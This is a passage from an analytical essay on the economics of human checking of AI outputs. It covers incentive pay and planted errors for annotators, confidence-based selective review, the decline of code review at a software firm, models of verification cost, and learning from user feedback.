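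Paying workers only for the errors they find also makes their pay irregular. A careful worker who checks 100 outputs at a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing. Most people would want some guaranteed pay, or higher average pay, to accept that risk. The buyer has to keep adjusting the reward as the model improves, because a worker's expected earnings halve when the error rate halves.

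### When a better model costs the buyer more

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, used a 2025 contracting model to analyse the problem of paying for accuracy, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Yin and colleagues, Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of the 1/p rule in which firms pay workers by accuracy and rational workers can rely on a nearly perfect AI model. Wharton's summary of the research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, adds that the AI model's failures are rare, unpredictable and sometimes very expensive.

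Even when people and AI together would produce the best results, a firm facing these costs may delay adopting a better model, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model that keeps people attentive. All three choices can be rational in the simple model. The table assumes that a check costs the worker $1, an uncorrected error costs the buyer $1,000, and the buyer pays for correct results.

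| Error rate | Bonus needed to get checks | Expected damage without checks | Cheaper choice for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | Pay for checks ($10) |
| 5% | $20 | $50 | Pay for checks ($20) |
| 3% | $33 | $30 | Accept the errors ($30) |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | Accept the errors ($10) |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | Accept the errors ($1) |

This buyer would lose money by replacing a model that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 3% of the time, but would gain by moving straight to one that errs 0.1% of the time. The paradox is therefore worst at a middle level of reliability, where paying for checks costs the buyer as much as going without them. The error rate at that point is √(e/L), which is about 3% when L is $1,000. If an error costs $1 million, the rate is 0.1%, and each output then costs the buyer $1,000 whether it pays for checks or not. Firms with the most to lose from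 an error would face the problem for longest as models improve.

Earlier models had similar results. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) found that an organisation that needs people's effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better algorithm can worsen the combined result because people working with it try less hard.

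*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment tried less hard when the AI made a confident prediction. This supports the assumption that effort falls, but it does not show how large a bonus would restore it.

Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Suppose a model has an average error rate of 1%, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of outputs. The error rate among those outputs is 20%, so a bonus of $5 is enough. Paying it only on those outputs costs an average of $0.25 per output, instead of $100. Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the formula, a tool that halves e also halves the bonus.

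### Test items with known answers

Buyers often mix in items whose answers they already know, called gold or golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies their use in collecting human preferences. In its model, the company estimates an annotator's commitment from n golden questions and pays a bonus on top of the base salary if the estimate is high enough.

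Checking annotators' work is difficult when they label preferences, because a careful annotator can disagree with the expected answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In one version of their model, an uncommitted annotator picks at random. If 95% of careful people choose the same answer to each golden question, a seven-question test that requires at least six expected answers passes about 96% of careful annotators and 6% of those who guess. If only 60% of careful people agree, a similarly reliable test needs about 260 questions.

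Liu and colleagues find that when annotators adjust their effort to the test, the shortfall shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would then remove slightly more than half of it. In ordinary hypothesis testing, by contrast, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of observations. The slower rate depends on annotators disliking risk. If they cared only about average pay, a single question could be enough.

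Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with annotators on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Their golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the traditional survey method, which tests attention by instructing people to give a particular answer.

Golden questions can expose random clicking, but they are much less useful against a worker who copies a good model's answers, because a model that is right 99% of the time will usually get the golden questions right too. Yin and colleagues therefore count ordinary golden questions among the schemes that fail as models improve.

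They propose planting errors instead. The buyer deliberately shows the worker a wrong answer from the AI on a random share ρ of items, and pays a bonus b if the worker corrects it. In the simple model, the worker checks if ρb is at least e. With planted errors on 5% of items, a bonus of $20 is enough, and the average cost is $1 per item however accurate the AI becomes. The buyer must also pay to create the test items, and 5% of the checking produces no new information.

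The buyer's cost depends on which items earn the bonus. Planting errors on 5% of items raises the total error rate the worker faces from 1% to 5.95%. If the buyer paid for every correct result, it would need a bonus of about $17 per item. That is much less than the $100 needed without planted errors, but 17 times the cost of paying only for corrected planted errors.

Yin and colleagues also calculate how many errors to plant to give the buyer the most precise statistical estimate for its money. More test items make workers try harder but leave fewer useful labels. Their example assumes that a worker's effort equals the share of errors the worker corrects, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. If each item also carries a fixed payment of $1, the bonus is $10 and test items are free to make, the best share of test items is about 9%. Workers would then correct about 90% of the model's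 errors.

The method works only if workers cannot recognise the test items without checking them. The buyer can create these items by altering the AI's answers or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Past mistakes are harder to spot, but the buyer needs a stock of them. If planted errors are obvious, workers will learn to look only for obvious errors. A worker at home may also consult a different model, whose answers the buyer cannot alter. The buyer would then have to find items that the other model gets wrong.

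Yin and colleagues estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to label, cuts the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on data from an election survey and about 70% on data from a study of proteins. These estimates come from simulations in which the researchers assumed how effort affects accuracy and what it costs, so the savings depend on real annotators responding to planted errors as the formula predicts.

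### An experiment on instructions and bonuses

Laux and colleagues tested accuracy pay on real people. They recruited 307 participants through Prolific and asked each to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. Participants received one of three sets of instructions:

- *Rules* set out specific conditions, including no steps, a maximum doorstep height of 2 cm and a handrail on any ramp.
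- *Incomplete rules* left out the height limit and the handrail.
- A *standard* said only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help.

Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers picked ten of a participant's labels at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were correct.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
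| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Participants with incomplete rules reached 76.8% accuracy, hardly better than the standard, so the missing details mattered. Those with both full rules and the bonus did best, at about 87%. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for participants with full rules, perhaps because extra effort helps more when people know what to look for.

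The design of the bonus helps explain why it achieved so little. A participant who is right 78% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Raising accuracy to 80% increases that chance to about 68%, which adds only 18p to the expected bonus. The researchers' expected payment was about £2, and most of it rewarded accuracy participants would have reached anyway. The simple model has the same weakness, because the buyer pays for every right result and not just the ones that required care.

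At £4.50 an hour, the rate in the participants' instructions, rules added about 5p of working time per 100 images and produced 10.7 more correct labels, or about half a penny per additional correct label. The bonus added about £2.10 in payments and time per 100 images and produced 1.9 more correct labels, or about £1.10 each. Elsewhere the paper gives £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, in which case the extra time cost nothing. Writing the rules also costs money, but even if that cost £1,000, rules would be cheaper than the bonus per additional correct label beyond about 8,500 images.

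This comparison favours rules because the researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. Participants given the standard could lose marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, although nobody had told them it needed one. Laux and colleagues reply that even participants with the rules made mistakes, and that different interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. This is a good defence if the buyer wants labels to match its own definition, but it is less convincing if the buyer wants the annotator's own judgment, as Laux and colleagues acknowledge for medical experts.

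The experiment also did not test vigilance against rare errors. Half of the entrances had barriers, and no model suggested answers, so participants had to look at every image to do well. Without any bonus, they were right 78% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, which suggests that people make some effort even when their pay does not depend on it. A different experiment would be needed to measure how long that effort would last if 99 out of 100 answers were already correct.

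## Deciding which outputs to check in deployment

A firm that can get people to check carefully still has to choose which outputs they check. In the total-cost formula, this choice sets s, the share of outputs checked, and each check costs k.

### A rule for one output

A check is worthwhile if it prevents more damage, on average, than it costs. It prevents damage only when the output is wrong and the checker notices. With p, q and L as in the previous section (the chance of an error, the chance that a check finds it and the loss if nobody does), the rule is:

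check if p × q × L > k

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. If an output has probability p of being wrong, checking it prevents an average of p × $800 in damage. The check is therefore worth its cost when p is above 5/800, or 0.625%, which is one wrong output in 160.

The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking a draft email with a 10% chance of a $20 error prevents $1.60 of damage on average. Checking a payment instruction with a 0.7% chance of a $10,000 error prevents $56. At $5 a check, the firm should check the payment and send the email without checking it, even though the email is about 14 times as likely to contain an error.

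The cost k should include the value of whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time. When reviewers are busy, their time is more valuable, so the firm should let more outputs through unchecked.

### Why the firm needs to know which outputs are doubtful

The rule needs a value of p for each output, but a firm often knows only the average. If the outputs also seem to have similar stakes and cost about the same to check, the rule gives the same answer for all of them, so the firm should check either all of them or none.

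A confidence signal is information that separates likely errors from likely successes before anyone checks, such as a confidence percentage that the model outputs with its answer. Suppose a signal flags 10% of outputs, and these contain 80% of the errors. The table uses the same $5 check, 80% detection rate and $1,000 loss, and shows the cost of checks plus the expected loss from the remaining errors.

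| Average error rate | Best policy without a signal | Cost per output | Cost per output when checking only flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Check everything | $9.00 | $7.70 |
| 0.5% | Check nothing | $5.00 | $2.30 |

At a 2% error rate, the signal saves money because the firm can skip 90% of its checks. At 0.5%, the average output is not worth checking, but the firm can still save money by using the signal to find a small group of outputs worth checking.

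A signal that sorts outputs well may still not change which ones are worth checking. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sent 27.7% of its cases to review, and those cases contained about 60% of its errors. The system was wrong on roughly 62% of the cases it sent to review and 16% of those it accepted. If a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, the flagged cases are worth checking when an error costs more than about $10, and the accepted ones when it costs more than about $40. Selective review is therefore best only when the cost of an error falls between those amounts. A medical error usually costs far more than $40, so at these error rates a hospital should check every case.

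### How much review measured tools needed

Firms that cannot estimate L often set a limit on errors instead. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much output people would have to review to meet such a limit in six kinds of document work, including extracting the terms of investment funds and reconciling account balances. Four models did each task in three set-ups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item, and to decline to answer where the document did not support an answer. In the third, it also re-read and corrected its own answers.

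Ahuja allowed errors in no more than 1% of items after review. For each tool that gave a confidence level, Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a cut-off and the other half to test it.

| Set-up | Share of output to review | Tests that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
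| With citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% figure follows from Ahuja's method, under which a reviewer has no basis for skipping any item when the tool states no confidence. But a firm that only wants to keep its average error rate below a limit can review items at random. The plain tool got 3.8% of items wrong, so reviewing a random 74% of them would have brought the average error rate down to 1%. For some tasks, the firm could review far fewer items. No model made errors in extracting fund terms, and a firm that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 items can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

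The stated confidence was also a weak guide to correctness. In the set-up with citations and confidence, a correct item had higher confidence than an incorrect one in about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The fall from 100% to 49% therefore probably exaggerates how much work the confidence signal itself can save.

Self-checking nearly doubled the running time without improving accuracy. Ahuja describes this set-up as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but it failed in just one more test than the set-up without self-checking, a difference too small to mean much. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which Ahuja expects to be harder.

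Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, made a larger comparison at Scale AI, the data vendor. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and any case below a cut-off went to a clinician. If a share c of cases skips review, the AI is right on a share a of those, and reviewers are right on a share h of the rest, then:

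reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. If a clinician's review costs $20, review for Sonnet 5 would cost $1.92 less per case, averaged over all cases. Comparing only the models' accuracy would not show this difference.

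Review covered more than a quarter of cases, for a gain of less than four percentage points, because Chatrath and colleagues left a margin for error. They chose each cut-off to reach 81% on half of the cases, then tested on the other half whether they could be confident of 76%. Under their assumption that h is 90%, random review would have needed to cover 48–49% of cases to reach 81% with either system. The confidence signal therefore reduced the share of cases needing review by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4.

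Comparing review rates at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better indicated which answers were correct. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because none of Qwen's available confidence cut-offs came close to the target and the one chosen gave 87.4% reliability. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different levels of confidence, and no cut-off met the requirement without sending every case to a clinician. Reviewing about 53% of cases at random would have reached 81% reliability, so Gemini's 100% review rate reflects the decision to treat all cases with the same stated confidence alike.

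Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the cases they receive. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify at a rate of 68%, while GPT-5.4 would need 80%. Using the same rate for every cut-off is a simplification, because a good signal sends clinicians the hardest cases.

Flagging a case can also change how a person judges it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 125 clinicians saw all the predictions of an inaccurate AI and 134 saw its predictions only when it was confident. Withholding the uncertain predictions restored some of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. But the clinicians in the second group still had more false negatives than clinicians working without AI, and this effect appeared only among those who had never used such tools. A firm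 that measures q on ordinary cases may therefore overestimate it for flagged ones.

### When the worker decides whether to check

In the economic models discussed so far, the firm chooses which outputs to check. Often, though, a worker decides both whether to use the foundation model and which of its outputs to check. The economic model by Huang and colleagues covers both decisions.

In their model, the worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to an AI, and then chooses how much effort x to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less. One formula they use is:

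q = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αx)

Here α measures the worker's skill at spotting errors. A worker who finds one redoes the task, which costs C and succeeds with probability r. If V is the difference to the worker between success and failure, the net benefit of checking is:

p × q × (r × V − C) − cost of checking

This is the checking rule with the cost of repairs included. In the firm's example, if redoing a task costs $20 and succeeds 75% of the time, the error rate above which a $5 check saves money rises from 0.625% to about 0.86%.

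With the paper's default values, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the worker values success 14 units more than failure. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the expected value of the result by 1.4 units (10% of 14) but saves the effort of doing the task. For a worker who is poor at spotting errors, with an α of 0.1, checking is never worth the effort. This worker is better off doing the task by hand if it takes 1.39 units of effort but delegating if it takes 1.41, so a trivial difference in effort cuts the success rate from 75% to 65%.

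The worker is slightly better off just above that point, but the employer is worse off. Success is worth 26 units to the employer, so it loses 2.6 from the lower success rate. It saves only about 0.4 from the worker's reduced effort, because it bears just 30% of that effort, so its net loss is about 2.2 units. A worker with an α of 1 would also delegate at this effort cost, but would catch about 60% of the AI's errors and raise the success rate to 81%. The same tool can therefore worsen one employee's results and improve another's even when both act sensibly.

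These defaults are illustrative, and the main version of the model assumes that every task is equally hard and that the worker knows how often the AI fails. Whatever the exact numbers, a firm cannot assume that its staff will follow its checking rule, because they bear the cost of checking but only part of the loss. The bonuses in the previous section are meant to solve this problem.

### What happened to review when output doubled

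Software companies offer the best evidence on what firms do when AI multiplies the work they have to check. A developer normally submits a code change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

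| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

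People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of them. If the reviewed share fell from 89% to 68% while the total grew to 3.1 times its original size, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because the unreviewed share of that larger total rose from 11% to 32%.

He and colleagues did not measure the quantities that determine whether this was a mistake. Under the checking rule, human reviewers should check fewer outputs when their time becomes scarce or when an automated review has already removed many of the errors. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They caution that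 these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so an increase in p × L could have gone unnoticed.

The need for human attention also caused delays. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion, controlling for the author, month and size of the change. The firm measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the reduced scrutiny.

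The company is an unusually favourable case. It set no limits on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to adopt them. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase in output, about 1.5-fold, to AI use, and they call their results an upper bound on what other companies might see. They describe the changes in review as trends within one firm and do not estimate how much of the change AI caused.

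*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Among the heaviest users of AI agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per line of code also declined for every type of change, which suggests that reviewers were reading less closely.

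Developers use AI to speed up their reviews much more often than to decide what to review closely. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Only 25% had used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved most attention, and 13% to choose between pull requests. Many may be missing the savings that a good signal of what to check could offer.

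### Checking as a limit on the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that what happened to code review will happen to work in general. As AI makes output cheap, they expect people's limited capacity to verify it to hold back economic growth. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing × available knowledge)

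cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time until somebody can tell whether the result was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee how a result will turn out, but verification becomes more expensive if experts' wages rise faster than their experience. For example, verification costs 50% more with an expert who has twice the experience and three times the wage.

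A task is automatable if the cost to automate it is below the wage, and verifiable if the cost to verify it is below a budget, B. Catalini and colleagues then define three shares of all tasks, and a gap:

- *Agent measurability* is the share of tasks that are automatable.
- *Human measurability* is the share that are verifiable.
- The *verifiable share* is the share that are both. Only this part of AI's work adds to output in the model.
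- The *measurability gap* is agent measurability minus human measurability.

More computing power and knowledge reduce the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result stays expensive because it takes human time and feedback is slow. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap between these two costs will widen, and that firms will find it profitable to deploy AI on tasks whose results they cannot afford to verify.

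The direction of this argument is plausible, because the price of AI output has fallen quickly and human review did not keep up with the amount of code at the company He and colleagues studied. But several parts of the model do not support conclusions as strong as those Catalini and colleagues draw.

### Problems with the measurability gap

The gap is a difference between two totals, so it does not show whether the automatable tasks are the same ones people can verify. In every row of this table except the last, half of all tasks are automatable and half are verifiable.

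| Automatable | Verifiable | Both | Measurability gap | Automatable but not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |

Catalini and colleagues write the verifiable share as a function of the gap, which equals the share of tasks that are automatable but not verifiable minus the share that are verifiable but not automatable. Only the first share is dangerous, and subtracting the second can hide it. A gap of zero can mean that people can verify every automated task or none of them, so the gap alone does not determine the verifiable share.

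The gap does work as a measure in the situation that concerns Catalini and colleagues most, where AI can do almost everything. In that case, hardly any task is verifiable but not automatable, so the gap is close to the share of work that nobody can verify, as in the last row. Until then, it would be better to report that share directly.

The formula for the cost to verify also counts waiting time as work. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, has an experience level of 1, and judges a business plan whose results will be known in a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the formula gives a cost of $200,000. But the expert might spend three hours on the plan, at a cost of $300, and do other work for the rest of the year.

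Catalini and colleagues anticipate this objection and say the cost reflects liability, because the person who approved the plan remains responsible until the outcome is known. Liability is a real cost, but it depends on the likelihood and size of a loss, not on the approver's wage. An expert who approves a $50 expense claim risks very little, even if an auditor will not look at it for a year. Separating the cost of the checker's time from the expected damage during the delay would solve this problem.

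Catalini and colleagues describe the budget B as the most anyone would pay for safety, or the economic value of the task, but their formula uses the same B for every task. Under the checking rule, the most a firm should pay for a check is p × q × L, which varies greatly. With q at 80% and L at $1,000, a firm should pay up to $8 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but only $0.80 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. A $5 check is therefore worth paying for only with the less reliable model, so some growth in unchecked work may be a sign that models have become more reliable. Conversely, if firms give AI more consequential tasks, L rises, and so does the amount they should be willing to spend on checks.

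### Whether firms would deploy work they cannot afford to check

When checking an AI's output costs too much, a firm can either deploy the output unchecked or give the task to a person. Suppose AI saves a firm $20 per task compared with an employee, after allowing for the employee's mistakes. The AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a check costs $50 and catches 80% of errors. The table shows the firm's gain from each way of using the AI.

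| Loss per error | Unchecked AI | Checked AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | −$32 | Unchecked AI |
| $10,000 | −$80 | −$50 | Employee |

If an error costs $1,000 and the firm bears the whole loss, deploying unchecked work is both profitable and sensible. If an error costs $10,000 and the firm bears the whole loss, the firm does better to keep the employee. But if the firm bore only $1,000 of that loss and outsiders bore the rest, it would deploy the AI anyway. The claim that firms will find unchecked deployment profitable therefore requires both a high cost of verification and an assumption about who bears the losses. Catalini and colleagues make this assumption when they argue that firms keep the gains and pass on much of the risk.

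The evidence from software does not settle the question. The company that He and colleagues studied let far more changes through without human review, but most of its pull requests received automated review. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because different systems share blind spots. The studies of correlated errors among AI judges support that warning, but an automated review can still be worth its small cost if it catches some errors.

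### Making checks cheaper

Better tools could reduce the cost to verify, which Catalini and colleagues treat as limited by human biology. They recommend investing in tools that make AI systems easier to inspect, but once a check becomes fully measurable, such as an automatic test of a program, they count it as execution instead of verification. This makes verification slow and human by definition. A firm deciding what to check cares about the total cost of establishing that an output is right, and automatic tests can reduce that total a great deal.

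Tools can also speed up human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review default judgments, in which a court rules against a defendant who has not responded. The assistant cites passages in the case documents to help reviewers check each legal requirement. It reduced review time by 24–34% and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. If a tool made the $5 check 30% cheaper and raised its detection rate from 80% to 85%, the minimum error rate at which checking pays would fall from 0.625% to about 0.41%, so the firm would have reason to check more outputs.

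Run records may already contain much of the information needed for cheaper checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run, so an early warning could have saved much of the later work. These figures probably overstate how easy detection would be, because a language model annotated the runs knowing that each had failed, and the sample included no successful runs, where similar evidence might have caused false alarms.

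Faster checks may also be less careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve one agent action after another stop paying close attention, and that long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need to notice mistakes. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not estimate how quickly q would fall. If a tool halved both the cost of a check and the chance of catching an error, the firm would gain nothing under the checking rule, and every output it checked would carry a greater risk of an undetected error.

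Time savings of the size measured so far would not have let the software company review every pull request with the same care as before. Its number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. With a tool that cut review time by 34%, those reviewers could have handled about 2.3 times the original number of pull requests. To review them all without lowering its standards, the company would have needed to cut the time per review by about 52%.

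## The argument that users will correct models cheaply

Paid reviewers are expensive, and a developer whose models' output grows faster than its staff soon has too few of them. Users already read most of what a model produces because they want to use the output. If the developer can learn about errors from what users do and write, it may get much of the correction it needs almost for free.

### Why user signals look so cheap

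A programmer using a coding model already has to decide whether to keep each line it suggests, so the model's developer pays only to collect and process those decisions. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert gives the example of image generators such as Midjourney, which show several images for each request. The companies then train their models on the images users select, and a paid annotator would charge to make the same selections.

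The supply of these judgments also grows with the product. A labelling budget buys a fixed number, but a service that doubles its users gets roughly twice as many judgments without a new labelling contract.

Users judge answers to questions that come from their own real tasks. They know what they wanted and can often test the answer by running the code or following the recipe, while an annotator who compares two answers to somebody else's question has to guess what that person wanted.

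Finally, every user gets the same trained model, so a correction that starts with one person's complaint can reach all the others. If one user spends a minute reporting an error and the fix saves a million others a minute each, it saves about 17,000 hours in total.

### What the signals would cost to buy

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assuming one in a thousand leaves one rating a week, the company receives 1.2 million ratings. Buying the same number at $1 each, near the bottom of the 2026 price range for a human preference, would cost $1.2 million a week, or about $62 million a year.

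Even if free ratings on this scale were worth $62 million, they would replace less than 1% of the roughly $7 billion a year that the industry spends on data vendors. They are probably worth less, because a thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison of two answers. Even with comparisons, going from 300,000 to 62 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 19% under the rule from Aouad and colleagues.

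User signals may be more valuable for finding rare errors. Suppose each of the 1.2 billion users receives ten answers a week, and a particular fault appears in one answer in a million. The fault then occurs 12,000 times a week. If half of the affected users notice it and one in a thousand of those reports it, the developer gets six reports a week. Paid reviewers would have to read about six million answers to find the fault six times, and at $1 per answer that would cost $6 million. The developer would still have to pick those six reports out of perhaps a million other ratings, but a model can do much of that sorting.

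### Economic models of learning from use

Economists have studied this process as data-enabled learning, also known as a data flywheel. Use produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. They focus mainly on competition, but their models also show what the argument for user correction assumes about the value of further data.

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, describe two firms that compete on price over many periods. A product's value to a customer is:

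value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any learning, N is the number of periods the firm has already served the market, and f is its learning function. Hagiu and Wright assume little about how fast the value of further data falls. The function can rise quickly, slowly or in jumps, but in the basic version it reaches a ceiling, beyond which more data add no value.

An entrant beats the incumbent in every period if its product's advantage in s is at least Δ:

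Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)]

The sum runs over all future periods (j = 0, 1, 2 and so on). I stands for the incumbent and E for the entrant. The discount factor δ is the present value of a dollar received one period later. Δ is therefore a weighted average of the lead that the incumbent's data would give it in each period if each firm had the whole market from now on.

The table uses a δ of 0.9 and an incumbent that has reached its ceiling of 10. The entrant has no data at first, so it starts 10 units behind in every row. The figures are invented.

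| Learning curve | Entrant's value from data, period by period | Advantage in s that the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off quickly | 0, 6, 9, then 10 | 1.44 |
| Rises slowly | 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 | 4.14 |
| Levels off quickly, but with a higher ceiling for the entrant | 0, 6, 9, then 12 | None |

An early lead lasts longest when both firms learn slowly and have similar ceilings. If most of the benefit comes from the first data a firm collects, an entrant soon catches up. An entrant that can eventually make better use of data may win even with no initial advantage, as in the last row. Hagiu and Wright therefore warn in *Is knowledge power?*, an article for general readers, that learning from customers does not guarantee a lasting barrier to rivals.

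These results depend on the entrant being able to overcome its early disadvantage by selling below cost until it has learned enough. Hagiu and Wright note that if prices had to be zero in every period, customers would choose the product that is better today, and the entrant would need an advantage of 10 in every row. Many people use chatbots for free, so a lead in data could protect those products much more than the table suggests.

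Users who supply the data may not gain from it. In this model, the losing firm's offer limits what the winner can charge, so the winner can raise its price as its product improves and keep the benefit of further learning. Hagiu and Wright expect that customers would get some of this benefit under a more general model of competition. They also distinguish learning across users, as when every driver's location improves Google Maps, from learning about one user, as when a thermostat adapts to a household. If a chatbot only remembers one person's preferences, that person's corrections don't improve it for other users.

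*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies the flywheel to foundation models. In its model, data and computing are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, so additional data are worth less and less unless computing grows too. When both grow together, economic value rises more than proportionally. Data also lose value with age. If firms accumulate useful data faster than existing data lose value, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market. If data lose value faster, similar firms can coexist.

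How quickly a rival can catch up depends heavily on how fast data lose their value. Suppose a leader's stock of data has stopped growing because new data only replace what has gone stale, and a rival starts with no data but gets just as much use. If data lose half their value each year, the rival has 75% of the leader's stock after two years. If they lose 10% a year, the rival has 19%. Preference data probably decay fairly quickly, since each new generation of models needs fresh comparisons.

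Zhang and Zhang take their production function from research on pretraining, and their assumption of increasing returns is hard to reconcile with the evidence on feedback. They argue that small technical gains can have large economic value. That may be true, but if quality rises as slowly with labels as Aouad and colleagues found, each extra unit of quality would have to be very valuable to keep the flywheel accelerating.

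A company other than the developer may gain some of the learning that comes from use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a two-period economic model in which a separate company, the deployer, adapts a developer's model for an application. As people use the application, the deployer learns to adapt that model at lower cost, which gives it a reason to keep the same model in the second period. This advantage disappears if the deployer's expertise carries over to a rival model.

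### How often users give signals

Explicit signals are deliberate feedback, such as a rating, while implicit signals are behaviour, such as accepting, editing or abandoning an output. A written reply such as "that's wrong" falls between the two, because the user means it as criticism but usually writes it to get a better answer rather than to train a future model.

Users rarely rate chatbot messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart, or "Love Reaction", on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a service whose users each receive ten answers a week would collect ten times as many ratings as the earlier calculation assumed.

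Critical replies are much more common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a site where people compare chatbots.

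| Signal | Data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart reaction | Meta's chatbot | About 0.1% of model messages |
| Praise in a reply | WildChat | 1.25% of user messages |
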